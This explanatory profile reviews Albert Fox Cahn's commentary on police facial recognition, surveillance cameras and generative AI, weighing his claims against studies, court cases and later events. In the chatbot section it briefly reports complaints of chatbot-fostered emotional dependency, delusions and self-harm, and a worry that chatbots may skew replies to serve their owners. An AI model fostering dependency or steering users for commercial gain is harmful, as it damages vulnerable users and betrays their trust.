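# Albert Fox Cahn's public commentary on AI policing and generative AI

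## Who Albert Fox Cahn is and where he writes

Albert Fox Cahn is an American lawyer and activist who founded the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), a New York civil rights group that campaigns against mass surveillance by police and other local agencies. Since 2019 he has written steadily for newspapers and magazines. He began with police cameras and facial recognition, later added chatbots and other generative AI, and has written throughout about the laws meant to govern these technologies. In his first book, *Move Slow and Upgrade* (2026), he and Evan Selinger, a philosopher at Rochester Institute of Technology, argue for gradual change backed by evidence over disruptive, untested inventions.

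### From antitrust law to S.T.O.P.

Cahn studied politics and philosophy at Brandeis University and law at Harvard, then joined the corporate law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges as an associate. Accounts of his work there differ in emphasis. Just Security's *Albert Fox Cahn*, an author's note from his time as S.T.O.P.'s director, mentions antitrust investigations, advice on mergers and class actions. S.T.O.P.'s more recent biography of its founder, *Albert Fox Cahn, Esq*, describes him advising Fortune 50 companies on technology policy, antitrust law and consumer privacy. The two publications he lists from those years lean towards antitrust: a 2013 issue of the newsletter *Cartel Watch* and a 2015 alert on a settlement by New York sightseeing companies. The biography also calls him a technologist, though it lists no technical degree.

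After Weil, he became the first legal director of the New York chapter of the Council on American-Islamic Relations, a Muslim civil rights organisation, and stayed for the first two years of Donald Trump's first presidency. In 2018 he helped to file a federal class action for women whom the New York Police Department (NYPD) had made to take off religious head coverings for their arrest photographs. The department changed its policy. According to S.T.O.P.'s *2023 Annual Report* (2024), the case ended in a $17.5 million settlement, worth between $7,000 and $13,000 to each of at least 3,600 people. The case predates S.T.O.P., which later specialised in such cases.

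S.T.O.P. began in 2019 in the living room of Cahn's apartment in Fort Greene, Brooklyn, according to *Surveillance Technology Oversight Project*, a profile by Brooklyn Org, one of the group's funders. Cahn told Brooklyn Org that he regards surveillance technology as "a force multiplier for injustice". Despite the word "oversight" in its name, S.T.O.P. early on described itself as "working to abolish local governments' systems of mass surveillance", with particular attention to their effects on Muslim Americans, immigrants, LGBTQ+ people, indigenous peoples and communities of color. The Urban Justice Center, a New York legal charity, hosted the group in its 2019–2020 programme for young organisations.

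By 2025 S.T.O.P. had outgrown the living room where it began, and Cahn decided to hand over its leadership. In *A New Chapter For S.T.O.P. & Me*, a letter to supporters, he listed $44 million in settlements for clients over the previous year, nearly a dozen freedom of information lawsuits and more than 20 state and city bills that the group had advanced. He wrote that an organisation of that size needed a different kind of leader, and that he would stay on "in a limited capacity" as founder-in-residence. The civil rights lawyer Michelle Dahl took over that October. In *Introducing our new Executive Director!*, Dahl (2025) wrote that Cahn would also sit on the board and keep working actively with the staff. The group's statements since then are primarily those of his successors.

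### Posts and fellowships

Cahn's author notes list many universities, and some of these affiliations are out of date. According to the Centre of Governance and Human Rights' *Albert Fox Cahn*, he is a visiting scholar practitioner at the centre and a visiting scholar at Pembroke College, both at Cambridge. His 2025 letter announced that he would spend a year at Cambridge, starting that autumn, researching and teaching on artificial intelligence and human rights. He is also practitioner-in-residence at the Information Law Institute of New York University's law school for 2026–27. Outside the universities, he belongs to the networks of Ashoka, which supports social entrepreneurs, and the conference organisation TED. TED (2022) chose him as a fellow that year for his campaigns against surveillance by state and local governments.

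Other affiliations have lapsed. The Daily Beast's *Albert Fox Cahn*, an older author page, lists a fellowship in technology and human rights at the Harvard Kennedy School's Carr Center and a visiting fellowship at Yale Law School's Information Society Project. His own biography now describes both as past, although NYU Law's *People* still lists the Yale fellowship as current. He was a fellow of NYU's Engelberg Center on Innovation Law and Policy by February 2020, when he spoke on a careers panel listed in NYU Law's *Intellectual Property and Information Law Past Events*. The Cambridge profile adds a past fellowship at Howard Law School.

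The Carr-Ryan Center's *Technology and Human Rights Fellowship* describes the Harvard programme as a group of 10 to 15 fellows a year who took part remotely. The New Profit "fellowship" in Cahn's biography was philanthropic rather than academic. New Profit, a philanthropic fund in Boston, gave S.T.O.P. a one-year unrestricted grant of $100,000 and provided Cahn with leadership coaching (New Profit, 2021).

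Practitioner posts, such as Cahn's at Cambridge and NYU, go to people whose knowledge comes from doing a job, in his case through lawsuits and lobbying, so that students and researchers can draw on it. NYU lists its practitioner-in-residence separately from its faculty and research fellows. Such an appointment is good evidence that people in the field value his experience. It does not mean that he has a doctorate, a record of peer-reviewed research or any training in computer science, or that the university endorses the opinions he publishes while he holds the post.

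### The commentary

Cahn's biography credits him with more than 100 articles, in the *New York Times*, the *Boston Globe*, *The Guardian*, *Wired*, *Slate*, *NBC Think*, *Newsweek* and elsewhere. That minimum dates back at least to his years as director, when the Federation of American Scientists' note *Albert Fox Cahn* credited him with over 100 op-eds.

The op-ed list beneath the biography doesn't allow a better count, because it covers the whole group's output and gives no bylines. It has more than 200 titles from between January 2019 and January 2026. The top one, *New York Mayor Eric Adams Built a Drone Dystopia* (Lee, 2026), argues against police drones and is by a colleague. Cahn did write *Mayor Adams*, an April 2023 attack on the NYPD's new machines in the New York *Daily News*, which has much the same target and calls them "knockoff RoboCops". Anyone who quotes "Cahn" from the list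 without opening the article will eventually attribute someone else's words to him.

*Albert Fox Cahn*, his archive page at the New York politics site Gotham Gazette, is a firmer guide to his early interests. It lists 25 articles, 13 of them from a column called "Surveillance and the City". The column began in autumn 2019 with city identity cards, facial recognition and the POST Act, a bill (later a law) to make the NYPD disclose its surveillance tools. From March 2020 it turned to the pandemic, covering emergency powers, contact tracing and Covid apps. In November 2021, writing outside the column, he asked the mayor to veto a city bill on AI bias.

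S.T.O.P.'s longer list shows the same progression and extends it. About fifteen of its 42 titles for 2020 deal with the pandemic, and much of the spring 2021 list is about vaccine passports. Abortion becomes a subject in 2022, with pieces on what phones and search histories could reveal to prosecutors. Chatbots appear regularly from 2023, in pieces on their use in classrooms, their role in an autistic teenager's life, and, in *The Hill* in July 2025, a federal court order on stored ChatGPT conversations. By 2025 some pieces criticize the federal government itself, including one in *Slate* on facial recognition under Trump. The subjects don't follow a strict order, though. Two articles on GPT-3, an early text generator from OpenAI, date from the summer of 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, and articles on New York police technology appear throughout.

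Much of this commentary draws on the idea of "legal firewalls", which Cahn named in a TED talk. These rules would stop police and other agencies from using information against people once somebody has collected it. In a note to supporters about the talk, Cahn (2022) proposed them in addition to privacy campaigners' usual focus on how companies collect personal data. On this view, a vaccine app and a chatbot pose the same problem as a street camera, because each leaves a record that the state may later ask for.

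### An advocate with cases in court

While Cahn was director, S.T.O.P. placed op-eds, brought lawsuits and drafted bills on the subjects he writes about, often in the same months. In 2023 it published 27 op-eds and backed a package of ten New York State bills, including a ban on geofence warrants, which are court orders that make a company hand over data on every phone in a given area. At least three of the op-eds argued for that ban. That spring S.T.O.P. sued Amazon and Starbucks for failing to warn customers that shops were collecting their biometric data (body measurements, such as face or hand shape). The suits relied on a New York City law that Cahn told supporters S.T.O.P. had helped to write.

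S.T.O.P. has continued to lobby without Cahn in charge. In its *Thanksgiving Newsletter 2025* (2025), the group said it had helped pass city bills that closed loopholes in the POST Act. Manis (2026), in *Dear Mamdani Newsletter*, called on New York's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, to ground police drones and ban facial recognition, a ban Cahn has long wanted. On 5 November 2026, S.T.O.P. welcomed the mayor's support for a bill to ban facial recognition in shops, arenas and other places open to the public.

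In 2023, S.T.O.P.'s supporters included the MacArthur Foundation, the Omidyar Network and DuckDuckGo, a company that markets its search engine on privacy. Weil, Cahn's former firm, was among those that gave free legal work or other in-kind help. Selinger, who later co-wrote with Cahn, was the group's scholar-in-residence.

None of this makes his claims false, but it does affect how to read them. A persuasive op-ed may help a bill pass, and a lawyer with a case to win has little reason to volunteer the other side's best evidence. But litigation also turns up facts that commentators without a legal team never see. In 2021 S.T.O.P. sued the NYPD on behalf of Amnesty International for records of facial recognition at the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests, and in late 2023 the department had to start handing them over. His articles are likely to be strongest where they rest on such documents, and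 they need more checking where they generalise about what a technology can or cannot do.

### The technologies in question

Facial recognition software compares a face in an image with stored faces and returns likely matches. A phone that unlocks for its owner compares the face with only one stored face. A police search is harder because it compares an unknown face with a whole collection.

A facial recognition search starts with a picture of the person the police want to identify, called the probe image, which might be a still from a shop camera or a photograph from social media. The software finds the face and converts it into a long list of numbers, called a template. Engineers have trained the software on many photographs so that pictures of the same person produce more similar templates than pictures of different people. The software then compares the probe's template with every template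 in a database, typically of arrest photographs, and gives each pair a similarity score. This produces a candidate list with the highest scores at the top. An analyst looks through the list and decides whether anyone on it resembles the person in the probe. If so, a detective receives the name as a lead and decides whether to check where the person was that day, look for other evidence, show a photograph to a witness, or go straight for an arrest.

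A high score means only that the software rates two images as similar. Many systems return a fixed number of candidates, so a search produces names even when the wanted person is not in the database. Larger databases also produce more false matches. If the software wrongly matches two strangers once in every 100,000 comparisons, a search through a million photographs will turn up about ten wrong people on average. The later steps are supposed to catch such mistakes, but they are not fully independent of the first. A witness who looks at a photograph the software picked for its likeness to the culprit may well see the same likeness.

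Algorithmic bias means errors or unfavourable decisions by an automated system that fall more heavily on some groups than on others. If a database holds 100,000 photographs from each of two groups, and face recognition software confuses strangers once in 100,000 comparisons within the first group but once in 10,000 within the second, then searching for someone from the first group will produce about one false match within that group, and searching for someone from the second will produce about ten. Such gaps can arise because the training photographs included too few faces from one group, or because cameras expose darker skin badly. Even with equal error rates, the software could affect groups unequally, because a search can wrongly pick out only people whose pictures are in the database, and a database of arrest photographs contains whoever the police have arrested. The term also covers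 systems unrelated to faces, such as software that ranks job applicants, a frequent subject of Cahn's, which can learn to repeat an employer's past preferences if it is trained on the employer's past decisions.

Generative AI produces text, images or other content in response to instructions. A text system begins as a model that learns from an enormous amount of writing to predict the next word or fragment of a word. Its developers then train it further so that its replies follow instructions and suit its users. To write a reply, it predicts one word or fragment, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Many image generators instead start with random visual noise and remove it step by step until a picture that fits the instruction is left.

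Albert Fox Cahn, a lawyer who started with police cameras, came to write about chatbots because people type their worries, plans and symptoms into them, and the company that runs the service may keep the conversation. Chatbots can also be wrong in a different way from facial recognition, which can pick the wrong record but one that belongs to a real person. A text generator can invent a court case or medical fact and state it as fluently as a true one, because a likely sequence of words need not be accurate.

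## Police facial recognition and subway cameras

In January 2021 Cahn called on New York to stop every government body in the state from using facial recognition. He and Caroline Magee, a law student and intern at S.T.O.P., argued for "a complete and categorical ban" in Gotham Gazette's *Expand the School Ban, End the Use of Facial Recognition*. New York had just become the first state to ban the technology in schools. On the day the article came out, S.T.O.P. and Amnesty International launched Ban the Scan, a campaign for bans in New York, New Delhi, Ulaanbaatar and other cities.

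### The argument from errors and the argument from protest

Cahn and Magee give two independent reasons for a ban. The first is that the software makes mistakes, and makes more of them with some groups than with others. They cite false arrests of Black men and a federal review that found higher error rates for Native American, Black and Asian faces. They add that New York's police made matters worse. When a blurry image of a man stealing beer produced no match, officers searched with a picture of the actor Woody Harrelson. In other cases they edited photographs to open a suspect's eyes or paste on a jaw. In a public records lawsuit that Cahn had brought, the NYPD disclosed more than 22,000 searches in three years. He and Magee write that officers increasingly used the searches for offences such as graffiti and shoplifting.

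The other reason is that, even if the software never makes a mistake, police could use it to identify everyone at a march or religious service from a single photograph, or to follow a person across the city for days. Greater accuracy makes this danger worse because it makes people easier to track.

This is why Cahn and Magee reject procedural safeguards. An audit can find errors and help reduce them, but a system with fewer errors is better at identifying protesters. Although they complain that police can track people without a warrant, they write that requiring one "still wouldn't be enough". They don't explain why, but the most likely reason is that people deciding whether to join a protest can't know who will later get permission to search the pictures, so some will stay away even if police need a warrant.

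In *Scan City*, S.T.O.P.'s report on the NYPD published that July, Manis, Cahn and colleagues (2021) give a legal reason. They discuss *Carpenter v. United States*, the 2018 case in which the Supreme Court rejected prolonged tracking of a phone without a warrant. They argue that even if judges extended that ruling to tracking by face, it would not cover the more common use of facial recognition, identifying somebody at a single moment. That is a good reason not to rely on the courts, but a legislature could still require a warrant for every search. Such a law would probably end most searches over graffiti, but it would leave the cameras and databases in place, and the argument from protest is about what a government could do with them.

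### What *Scan City* found

Manis and colleagues used published accuracy tests, police documents, press reports and court cases to describe a decade of facial recognition at the NYPD, but tested no software themselves. The police system that pools camera footage had about 6,000 cameras in 2017, and by 2019 a senior official spoke of 20,000. Officers made 2,878 arrests following facial recognition searches in the first five and a half years. The 22,000 searches cover a different period, so the two figures can't be used to calculate an arrest rate, and neither measures how often the police had the wrong person.

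They cite a 2019 study in which eight tools misjudged pairs of white faces about 10% of the time and pairs of Black or Asian faces almost twice as often. They also cite the federal review, by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in which some systems made up to 100 times as many errors with Black and Asian faces as with white ones. Neither figure describes facial recognition in general, because the error gap depends heavily on the system and on how the test counts mistakes.

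Some of the examples in the two texts are weaker evidence than they seem. The article correctly says that Amazon's software labeled Oprah Winfrey as male, but guessing someone's gender is a different task from finding a face in a database. Both texts also cite a test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in which Amazon's software matched 28 members of Congress to arrest photographs of other people. The ACLU had kept the default setting, which accepted any match the software scored at 80% confidence or more. Amazon replied that it recommended 99% for police work, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. *Scan City* mentions the setting, which the article omits, and adds that as late as 2019 Amazon was privately helping police clients set thresholds below its own recommendation.

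*Scan City* is stronger on what officers do with a result. In 2018 New York police arrested a man for stealing socks from a T.J. Maxx shop months earlier. They had run the shop's footage through facial recognition software, then texted a security guard one photograph and asked whether this was the person. Because the guard had only that photograph, the answer was hardly an independent check. The man's wife had been in labour at the time of the theft, and he had pictures of himself at the hospital, but prosecutors refused to drop the case. In 2020 the NYPD banned searches with celebrity lookalikes but still let officers alter photographs.

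### Wrongful arrests since 2021

*Scan City* named three Black men who were suing over false matches, two in Detroit and one in New Jersey. There is now much more evidence. In January 2025 the *Washington Post* published an investigation, which Lazzaro (2025) summarised for *Fortune* in *Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased*. The newspaper found 15 police departments in 12 states that had arrested people based on facial recognition without other evidence, despite local standards. It described eight wrongful arrests in detail, seven of them of Black people. Police failed to check alibis in six of the cases, failed to collect key evidence in five, and ignored DNA and fingerprints that pointed to somebody else in one.

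These findings support the argument from errors, although eight cases are too few to measure how much of the racial pattern comes from the software. Some of the pattern may come from the arrest databases, since Lazzaro notes that police arrest Black people more often for minor crimes. The findings also support Cahn's claim that more procedures would not solve the problem, because officers in some departments ignored the procedures they already had.

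The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in the United States by March 2026. That June, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* put the number at over a dozen. The man in the headline had told police that he was more than 300 miles away when somebody tried to lure a child from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. All such counts are minimums because most departments don't have to report their searches and many defendants never learn that software identified them. Without a total for searches or for the arrests that follow them, nobody can calculate a rate of wrongful arrest from the known cases.

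The case of Angela Lipps shows that the algorithm may play only a small part in a wrongful arrest. In July 2025 police in Tennessee arrested Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, for bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) sets out her account from the lawsuit she filed that September. A woman had used a fake identity card at several banks around Fargo. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the card's photograph through facial recognition software, which returned a picture of Lipps from social media, and a Fargo detective asked for a warrant. Lipps spent more than five months in jail, some of it while Tennessee dealt with unrelated probation matters, before bank records showed she had been in Tennessee during the thefts. By then she had lost her home and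 her car.

The photograph on a fake card may not show the person carrying it, so even a perfect match would not have established who stood at the counter. According to the complaint, Lipps looked nothing like the woman in the banks' footage. Better software might therefore have made no difference, but a detective could have spared her the arrest by comparing the pictures or asking where she had been. Lipps is white, so her case bears on whether facial recognition leads to wrongful arrests, not on whether its error rates differ by race. Fargo's former police chief said in March 2026 that there had been "investigative errors" and that officers should not have used the tool. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026) reports that the city denies all her allegations and wants the court to dismiss the case.

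### Current accuracy tests

The software has improved a great deal since Cahn and Magee wrote. The Federation of American Scientists reports that in NIST's tests of products that companies choose to submit, the error rate for finding a mugshot in a large collection fell by a factor of five between 2020 and 2025. When searching 1.6 million mugshots, the best system returned a false match about once in 300 searches and missed a correct match about once in 2,000.

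Police often start from much worse pictures. The best mugshot system missed about one in 30 faces when it searched visa photographs for people captured by a kiosk camera, compared with one in 500 for good images. Street and shop footage is even harder to match, and researchers have no large collection of such images with known identities to measure the errors.

The gap between demographic groups has been slower to close. Among the ten best systems, false matches were on average about 23 times as common for West African faces as for Eastern European ones, and 4.6 times as common for women as for men. However, NIST uses country of origin as a stand-in for race, and photographs from different countries may differ in lighting or camera quality. The chief scientist of one leading company told the Federation that the racial gap in practice is closer to 1.5 times. A large ratio between two very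 small error rates may matter little for unlocking a phone, but it matters more when police search a huge database with a poor image.

Cahn and Magee wrote that facial recognition "simply doesn't work, at least not as well as advertised". That claim is now out of date for good photographs and hard to judge for bad ones. Their claim that the technology makes more errors for some groups than for others still holds. Their argument about protest doesn't depend on accuracy tests, except that every gain in accuracy makes the surveillance they fear more practical.

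### "Only a lead"

Police departments reply that a match is only a lead, which detectives must confirm before they arrest anyone. Vendors agree, and in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, Vagle quotes the maker of the software in the Lipps case saying that "independent corroboration by trained law enforcement professionals is required". By this reasoning, a match is like an anonymous tip, often wrong but worth checking.

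Some of these tips have been valuable. London's Metropolitan Police reports 100 arrests from facial recognition with mounted cameras, including that of a kidnapping suspect, and police in New Delhi used the technology to identify almost 3,000 missing children, according to the Federation of American Scientists. These totals don't show how many of these people the police would have found anyway. Still, a categorical ban would mean losing the cases that depended on the software. Cahn and Magee never weigh that loss, although New Delhi is one of the cities their campaign named.

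The reply answers the argument from errors only if officers follow the rule. Vagle argues that they are prone to break it, because people tend to defer to a machine's output over their own judgement. A lawsuit over an arrest in Florence, Kentucky, concerns what happens when officers don't follow the rule. Police there arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 over a fraudulent cheque, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He says in the suit that the department's own policy treated matches as leads only. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge let the suit go ahead in November 2026, holding that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

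Manis and colleagues had predicted in 2021 that a match alone was unlikely to justify an arrest. If other judges follow the Kentucky ruling, police will have a financial reason to check their matches even without a ban. But the remedy comes late and reaches only people who find out about the search. Prosecutors often don't disclose a match because police treat it as a lead, not as evidence. *Scan City* cites a Florida case in which prosecutors could withhold the other candidates the software had returned, which might have helped the defence cast doubt on the match. A law requiring both corroboration and disclosure would address much of the argument based on errors.

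It would do little to address the argument that facial recognition deters protest, since police need only a lead to identify someone in a crowd. *Scan City* recounts that Baltimore police used facial recognition to identify and arrest people during the 2015 protests over the death of Freddie Gray. It is much harder to establish how many people stay home because they fear this kind of identification, and neither text offers a measurement.

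### Disclosure, and two articles from 2025

Cahn campaigned for disclosure as a first step before New York City adopted the POST Act, its law on police surveillance tools. In the *Fast Company* article *New York City could be the turning point in the fight*, he called the bill's terms "deceptively modest". The bill would require the NYPD to publish a privacy policy for each tool and undergo a yearly audit, and he expected other cities to take note. He returned to the law in *Wired* in 2021. By then the department had published its policy on facial recognition, and Manis and colleagues complained that it left out even the suppliers' names. Their complaint helps explain why Cahn had moved on to calling for a ban, because a disclosure law is of limited use if the police decide how much to disclose.

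S.T.O.P.'s list of op-eds includes two articles from 2025 that take the argument further. Jason Taper, not Cahn, wrote the one in *Slate*, *Facial Recognition Is Getting a Lot More Invasive Under Trump* (Taper, 2025). It begins with a US citizen whom immigration agents held for 30 hours after a supposed biometric confirmation of his identity. Taper argues that a perfectly accurate system could be "the most dangerous possibility of all", because agents could use it to pick out the president's opponents at protests. This is a better reason than the 2021 article gave for doubting warrants, which protect people only when officials obey judges.

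The other article, The Atlantic's *The Facial-Recognition Sham* (2025), is about anonymity online. It warns that an internet tied to people's real identities would give companies and government agencies more power to track them. It appears in S.T.O.P.'s *Full Op-Ed Archive*, but the entry doesn't establish that Cahn wrote it.

### Subway cameras and surveillance solutionism

In September 2022, New York Governor Kathy Hochul announced a three-year project to put two cameras in each of New York City's nearly 6,400 subway cars, the Associated Press reported. Cahn attacked the plan in *Wired* and repeated his argument that week in a letter to S.T.O.P.'s supporters, *Stop Subway Surveillance Solutionism* (2022). "Surveillance solutionism" is his term for the belief that more tracking can solve any problem.

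Cahn argued that officials had misread the problem and chosen a tool that would not fix it. He wrote that subway crime had fallen by 21% over the summer and that passengers were staying away because they now worked from home. He said cameras were "great at capturing crime scenes for the evening news" but terrible at preventing crime, so the new ones would only make people more afraid of a system that was getting safer.

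Part of Hochul's stated aim was to reassure people. She said the cameras would give them "great peace of mind", according to ASIS International's *NYC Invests in Subway Car Surveillance to Soothe Rider Concerns*, and a fall in crime doesn't refute that reason for installing them. Cahn responds that footage of violence feeds fear, which is plausible, but his letter gives no evidence for it.

He went further on prevention, telling the newspaper amNY that "Big Brother's spying never prevented crime before". That is too strong, because cameras do prevent some crime. *Public Area CCTV and Crime Prevention* (Welsh and Farrington, 2009) combined the results of studies that compared places with and without cameras, and found that crime fell by 16% more where there were cameras. Most of the effect came from car parks. On public transport the fall was 23%, but the studies varied so much that it could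 have been chance. A larger review by Piza, Welsh and colleagues in 2019 put the overall reduction at 13% and found no significant effect on violent crime, which frightens passengers most.

Cahn had made a related argument earlier in 2022, after a gunman opened fire on a packed subway car. In Gotham Gazette's *Subway Shooting Showcases Surveillance's Shortcomings*, he pointed out that key cameras had failed and that police had solved the case with the gun's serial number, a wanted poster and calls from the public. One case can't show that cameras are useless to detectives, and the failures are at least as good a reason to repair the cameras as to abandon them. His objection to the weapons scanners that Mayor Eric Adams then proposed is more precise. At high sensitivity, the scanners will lead police to stop people over laptops and umbrellas, while at low sensitivity they will miss most handguns.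 Police could also choose a stricter setting at stations used mostly by people of color.

Cahn says less about the use of recordings after a crime. That use connects the subway cameras to his case against facial recognition, because train footage can provide the image for a facial recognition search whether or not the camera deterred anyone.

### Ring and Flock

By 2026 Cahn was making the same criticism of cameras that people buy for themselves. Ring, an Amazon company, sells video doorbells, and Flock sells police departments and homeowners' associations cameras that read number plates. Cahn told Hendrix (2026), in the interview *In Age of Disruption, a Defense of Incrementalism*, that the companies "never actually had the data to show that they reduced crime". He preferred window bars, better locks and lights on timers, which he and Selinger would call upgrades, because a householder can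 see what they do and how they fail. He also thought that the stream of alerts from Ring's neighbourhood app left his own relatives more anxious about where they lived.

This position is more careful than his position on subway cameras. He no longer needs to show that cameras never work, only that the seller should have evidence before the buyer takes on the risk. He also gave no figures for locks or lights, though a lock doesn't record people walking past.

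Flock's cameras keep such records. Cahn said that buyers installed them to prevent crime and that others have since used them for immigration enforcement and abortion prosecutions. That objection would apply even if the cameras greatly reduced burglary, and it is the one his "legal firewalls" would address, by limiting how the state may use the records.

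## Generative AI, from GPT-3 to a 2026 book

On 8 September 2020 *The Guardian* ran an op-ed under the name of the text generator GPT-3 and asked human readers in the headline whether they were scared yet. Four days later it ran Cahn's reply, *A human wrote this article. You shouldn't be scared of GPT-3*. He argued that people had written the op-ed with a machine's help, much as writers have used spellcheckers since the early 1980s.

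### Who wrote the GPT-3 op-ed

According to the blog post *Will GPT-3's AI make writers obsolete?*, staff at the newspaper wrote the instructions, and Liam Porr, a computer science student at Berkeley, fed them to GPT-3. They asked for about 500 words in simple language on why humans have nothing to fear from AI. They also supplied an opening in which an AI introduces itself, mentions Stephen Hawking's warning about the end of the human race, and promises that AI will not destroy humans. GPT-3 produced eight drafts, and editors spliced the best passages together. Cahn wrote that they discarded nearly 90% of the output, which is about the share lost in cutting eight drafts to the length of one.

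He concluded that the op-ed was a human work from start to finish. People had chosen its argument, perspective, goal and format, and he called these choices "the defining feature of authorship". He compared it to a car on cruise control, which isn't self-driving just because the driver's foot is off the pedal.

Cahn's facts are right, but the 90% figure proves less than he suggests. In a note quoted by Mind Matters (2020), the editors said they could have run any one of the essays whole but combined them to show the range of styles, so they weren't salvaging a few usable lines from poor output. They also said the piece took less time to edit than many human op-eds, and human writers keep their bylines even when editors cut heavily.

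A bigger problem with his definition of authorship is that editors often set a column's subject, length and even the side to take, yet the columnist is still the author because the columnist finds the reasons and the words. GPT-3 did that part here. According to the editors, each draft advanced a different argument, so the staff had set the conclusion but not the case for it. The newspaper's opinion editor told Press Gazette that GPT-3 had "an interesting perspective on things", although her staff had supplied some of that perspective in the opening lines.

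Allison Parrish, a poet and programmer, also refused to credit the machine, but for a different reason. Laura Smith reports in *California* magazine that Parrish likened crediting AI with the op-ed to crediting the Pharaoh with the pyramids instead of the workers who built them. The workers in her analogy were the people who built GPT-3 and combined its drafts. By Cahn's definition, however, the Pharaoh would have the best claim to credit, because he chose what to build and why.

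A better reason to keep a machine's name off an article is that the machine can't take responsibility for it. Unlike a columnist, GPT-3 could not turn down a commission or be held accountable for what appeared in print. Cahn comes close to this argument when he writes that such machines "have no volition", but he never explains why an author needs volition.

### Originality, then and now

In his reply, Cahn also wrote that these systems only do what people tell them to do, have no originality, and can't replace human writers. He added "at least for now" only to his claim that the danger to writers' jobs was largely a phantom, and put no time limit on the other claims.

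This was a fair description of GPT-3. When Smith tried to write a story with a game built on the model, a character in a full body cast turned round to look behind him, and she had to delete whole sections. But the description has proved wrong about what such systems can ever do. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open mathematics problems. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported that month in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

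*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. 42% have a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs, and 14 others needed repairs. Only about a fifth of the results are counterexamples, which a machine can sometimes find by trying many cases. Most are general proofs, and a proof nobody had found before is original by any ordinary standard.

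The mathematics is also a hard case for Cahn's definition of authorship. People at OpenAI set the goal and wrote the prompt, but the model found the argument, which is most of the work in mathematics. Mathematicians usually name the person who proved a theorem as its author, even if somebody else posed the question. People did more in an earlier release, in August 2026, of solutions to ten problems. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, they worked with the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts.

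None of this settles whether the model has a will. It worked toward goals that people had given it, as Cahn said machines do, but nobody told it which steps to take. The phrase "only doing what we tell them to do" therefore now describes much less of what happens between the prompt and the result.

### Chatbots as friends and as records

Cahn, who in 2020 had told readers not to mistake a text generator for an author, warned in January 2024 that people would mistake one for a friend. He wrote the piece, *Don't Talk to People Like They're Chatbots* (Cahn and Schneier, 2024), for *The Atlantic* with security technologist Bruce Schneier. They admit that both had caught themselves typing "please" to ChatGPT, and they worry that friendly conversation will make users forget that a company built the system and collects what they tell it. They don't claim that the major chatbots already skew their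 replies to suit their owners' business, but they expect market pressure to push that way.

Their other worry is that people who spend years giving chatbots blunt, precise orders will start to talk to each other the same way. They cite only indirect evidence, an experiment in which positive autocomplete suggestions led people to write more positive restaurant reviews. That shows software influencing a text while someone is writing it, but not that the habit carries over to conversation with friends. The first worry depends on chatbots that reward ordinary warm conversation, and the second on chatbots that work best with curt commands, so the first grows and the second shrinks as chatbots get better at conversation. Cahn and Schneier concede that they don't know whether the harm would reach one user in a billion or a large share of users.

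Cahn and Schneier could only speculate about dependency in 2024, but their worry about false friends now has more support. Meetali Jain, a lawyer who represents clients in cases against chatbot companies, estimates that about 250 people have contacted her organisation since May 2024 about harms they attribute to chatbots, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Misaligned* (2026). They describe emotional dependency, withdrawal from relationships, delusions, self-harm and suicide. People who contact a lawyer aren't a representative sample of users, so the estimate doesn't show how common such harm is, and a complaint doesn't prove that a chatbot caused it.

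S.T.O.P.'s list of op-eds, which gives no bylines, also includes *An Autistic Teenager Fell Hard for a Chatbot*, published in *The Atlantic* in December 2024, and the July 2025 article in *The Hill* on ChatGPT records. The article in *The Hill* is by Darío Maestro, the group's senior legal fellow, not Cahn.

Maestro's article, *ChatGPT promised to forget user conversations. A federal court ended that*, applies Cahn's idea of legal firewalls to chatbots. OpenAI normally deleted most chats within 30 days. In a copyright suit by the *New York Times*, a federal judge ordered the company to keep them, including those users had deleted. Maestro concluded that a privacy policy is only a promise, which a court or a new owner can override, and he called for laws that limit what companies collect and what courts can do with it.

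He overstated the order's reach when he wrote that it covered all users' logs. In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), OpenAI said that the order didn't affect ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu versions, or business customers whose contracts rule out any storage. The company's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, though it still holds some from April to September of that year. OpenAI was fighting the order and had good reason to present itself as protective of its users. Still, the episode bears out Maestro's main point, because for several months OpenAI kept chats that users had deleted, despite its promise to erase them.

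### Upgrades and lottery tickets

In *Move Slow and Upgrade*, which Cambridge University Press published on 5 February 2026, Cahn and his co-author Evan Selinger widen the argument to technological change in general. They contrast upgrades, which are gradual and based on evidence, with "innovation", their shorthand for change that is disruptive (it fractures the status quo) and discontinuous (it happens all at once). To clean up a lake, for example, an upgrader would tighten environmental rules over decades, while the kind of innovator they criticise would add an invasive species.

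One difference, Selinger and Cahn write, is that enthusiasts for disruption plan for the best case, while upgraders plan for the median case, the middle of the plausible range. They compare innovation to spending a dollar on a lottery ticket and an upgrade to putting that dollar in the bank.

A lottery ticket is a bad bet by design, because the operator pays out less than it takes in. Case studies picked by the authors can't show whether disruptive technology is a bad bet on average. Their cases include the metaverse, cryptocurrency and software that monitored students taking exams at home during the pandemic. The lottery comparison fits a school that buys one exam-monitoring system much better than an investor who backs fifty start-ups. The investor can lose money on most of them and still come out ahead, but the school hasn't spread its bets, and if the system fails, its students bear much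 of the harm.

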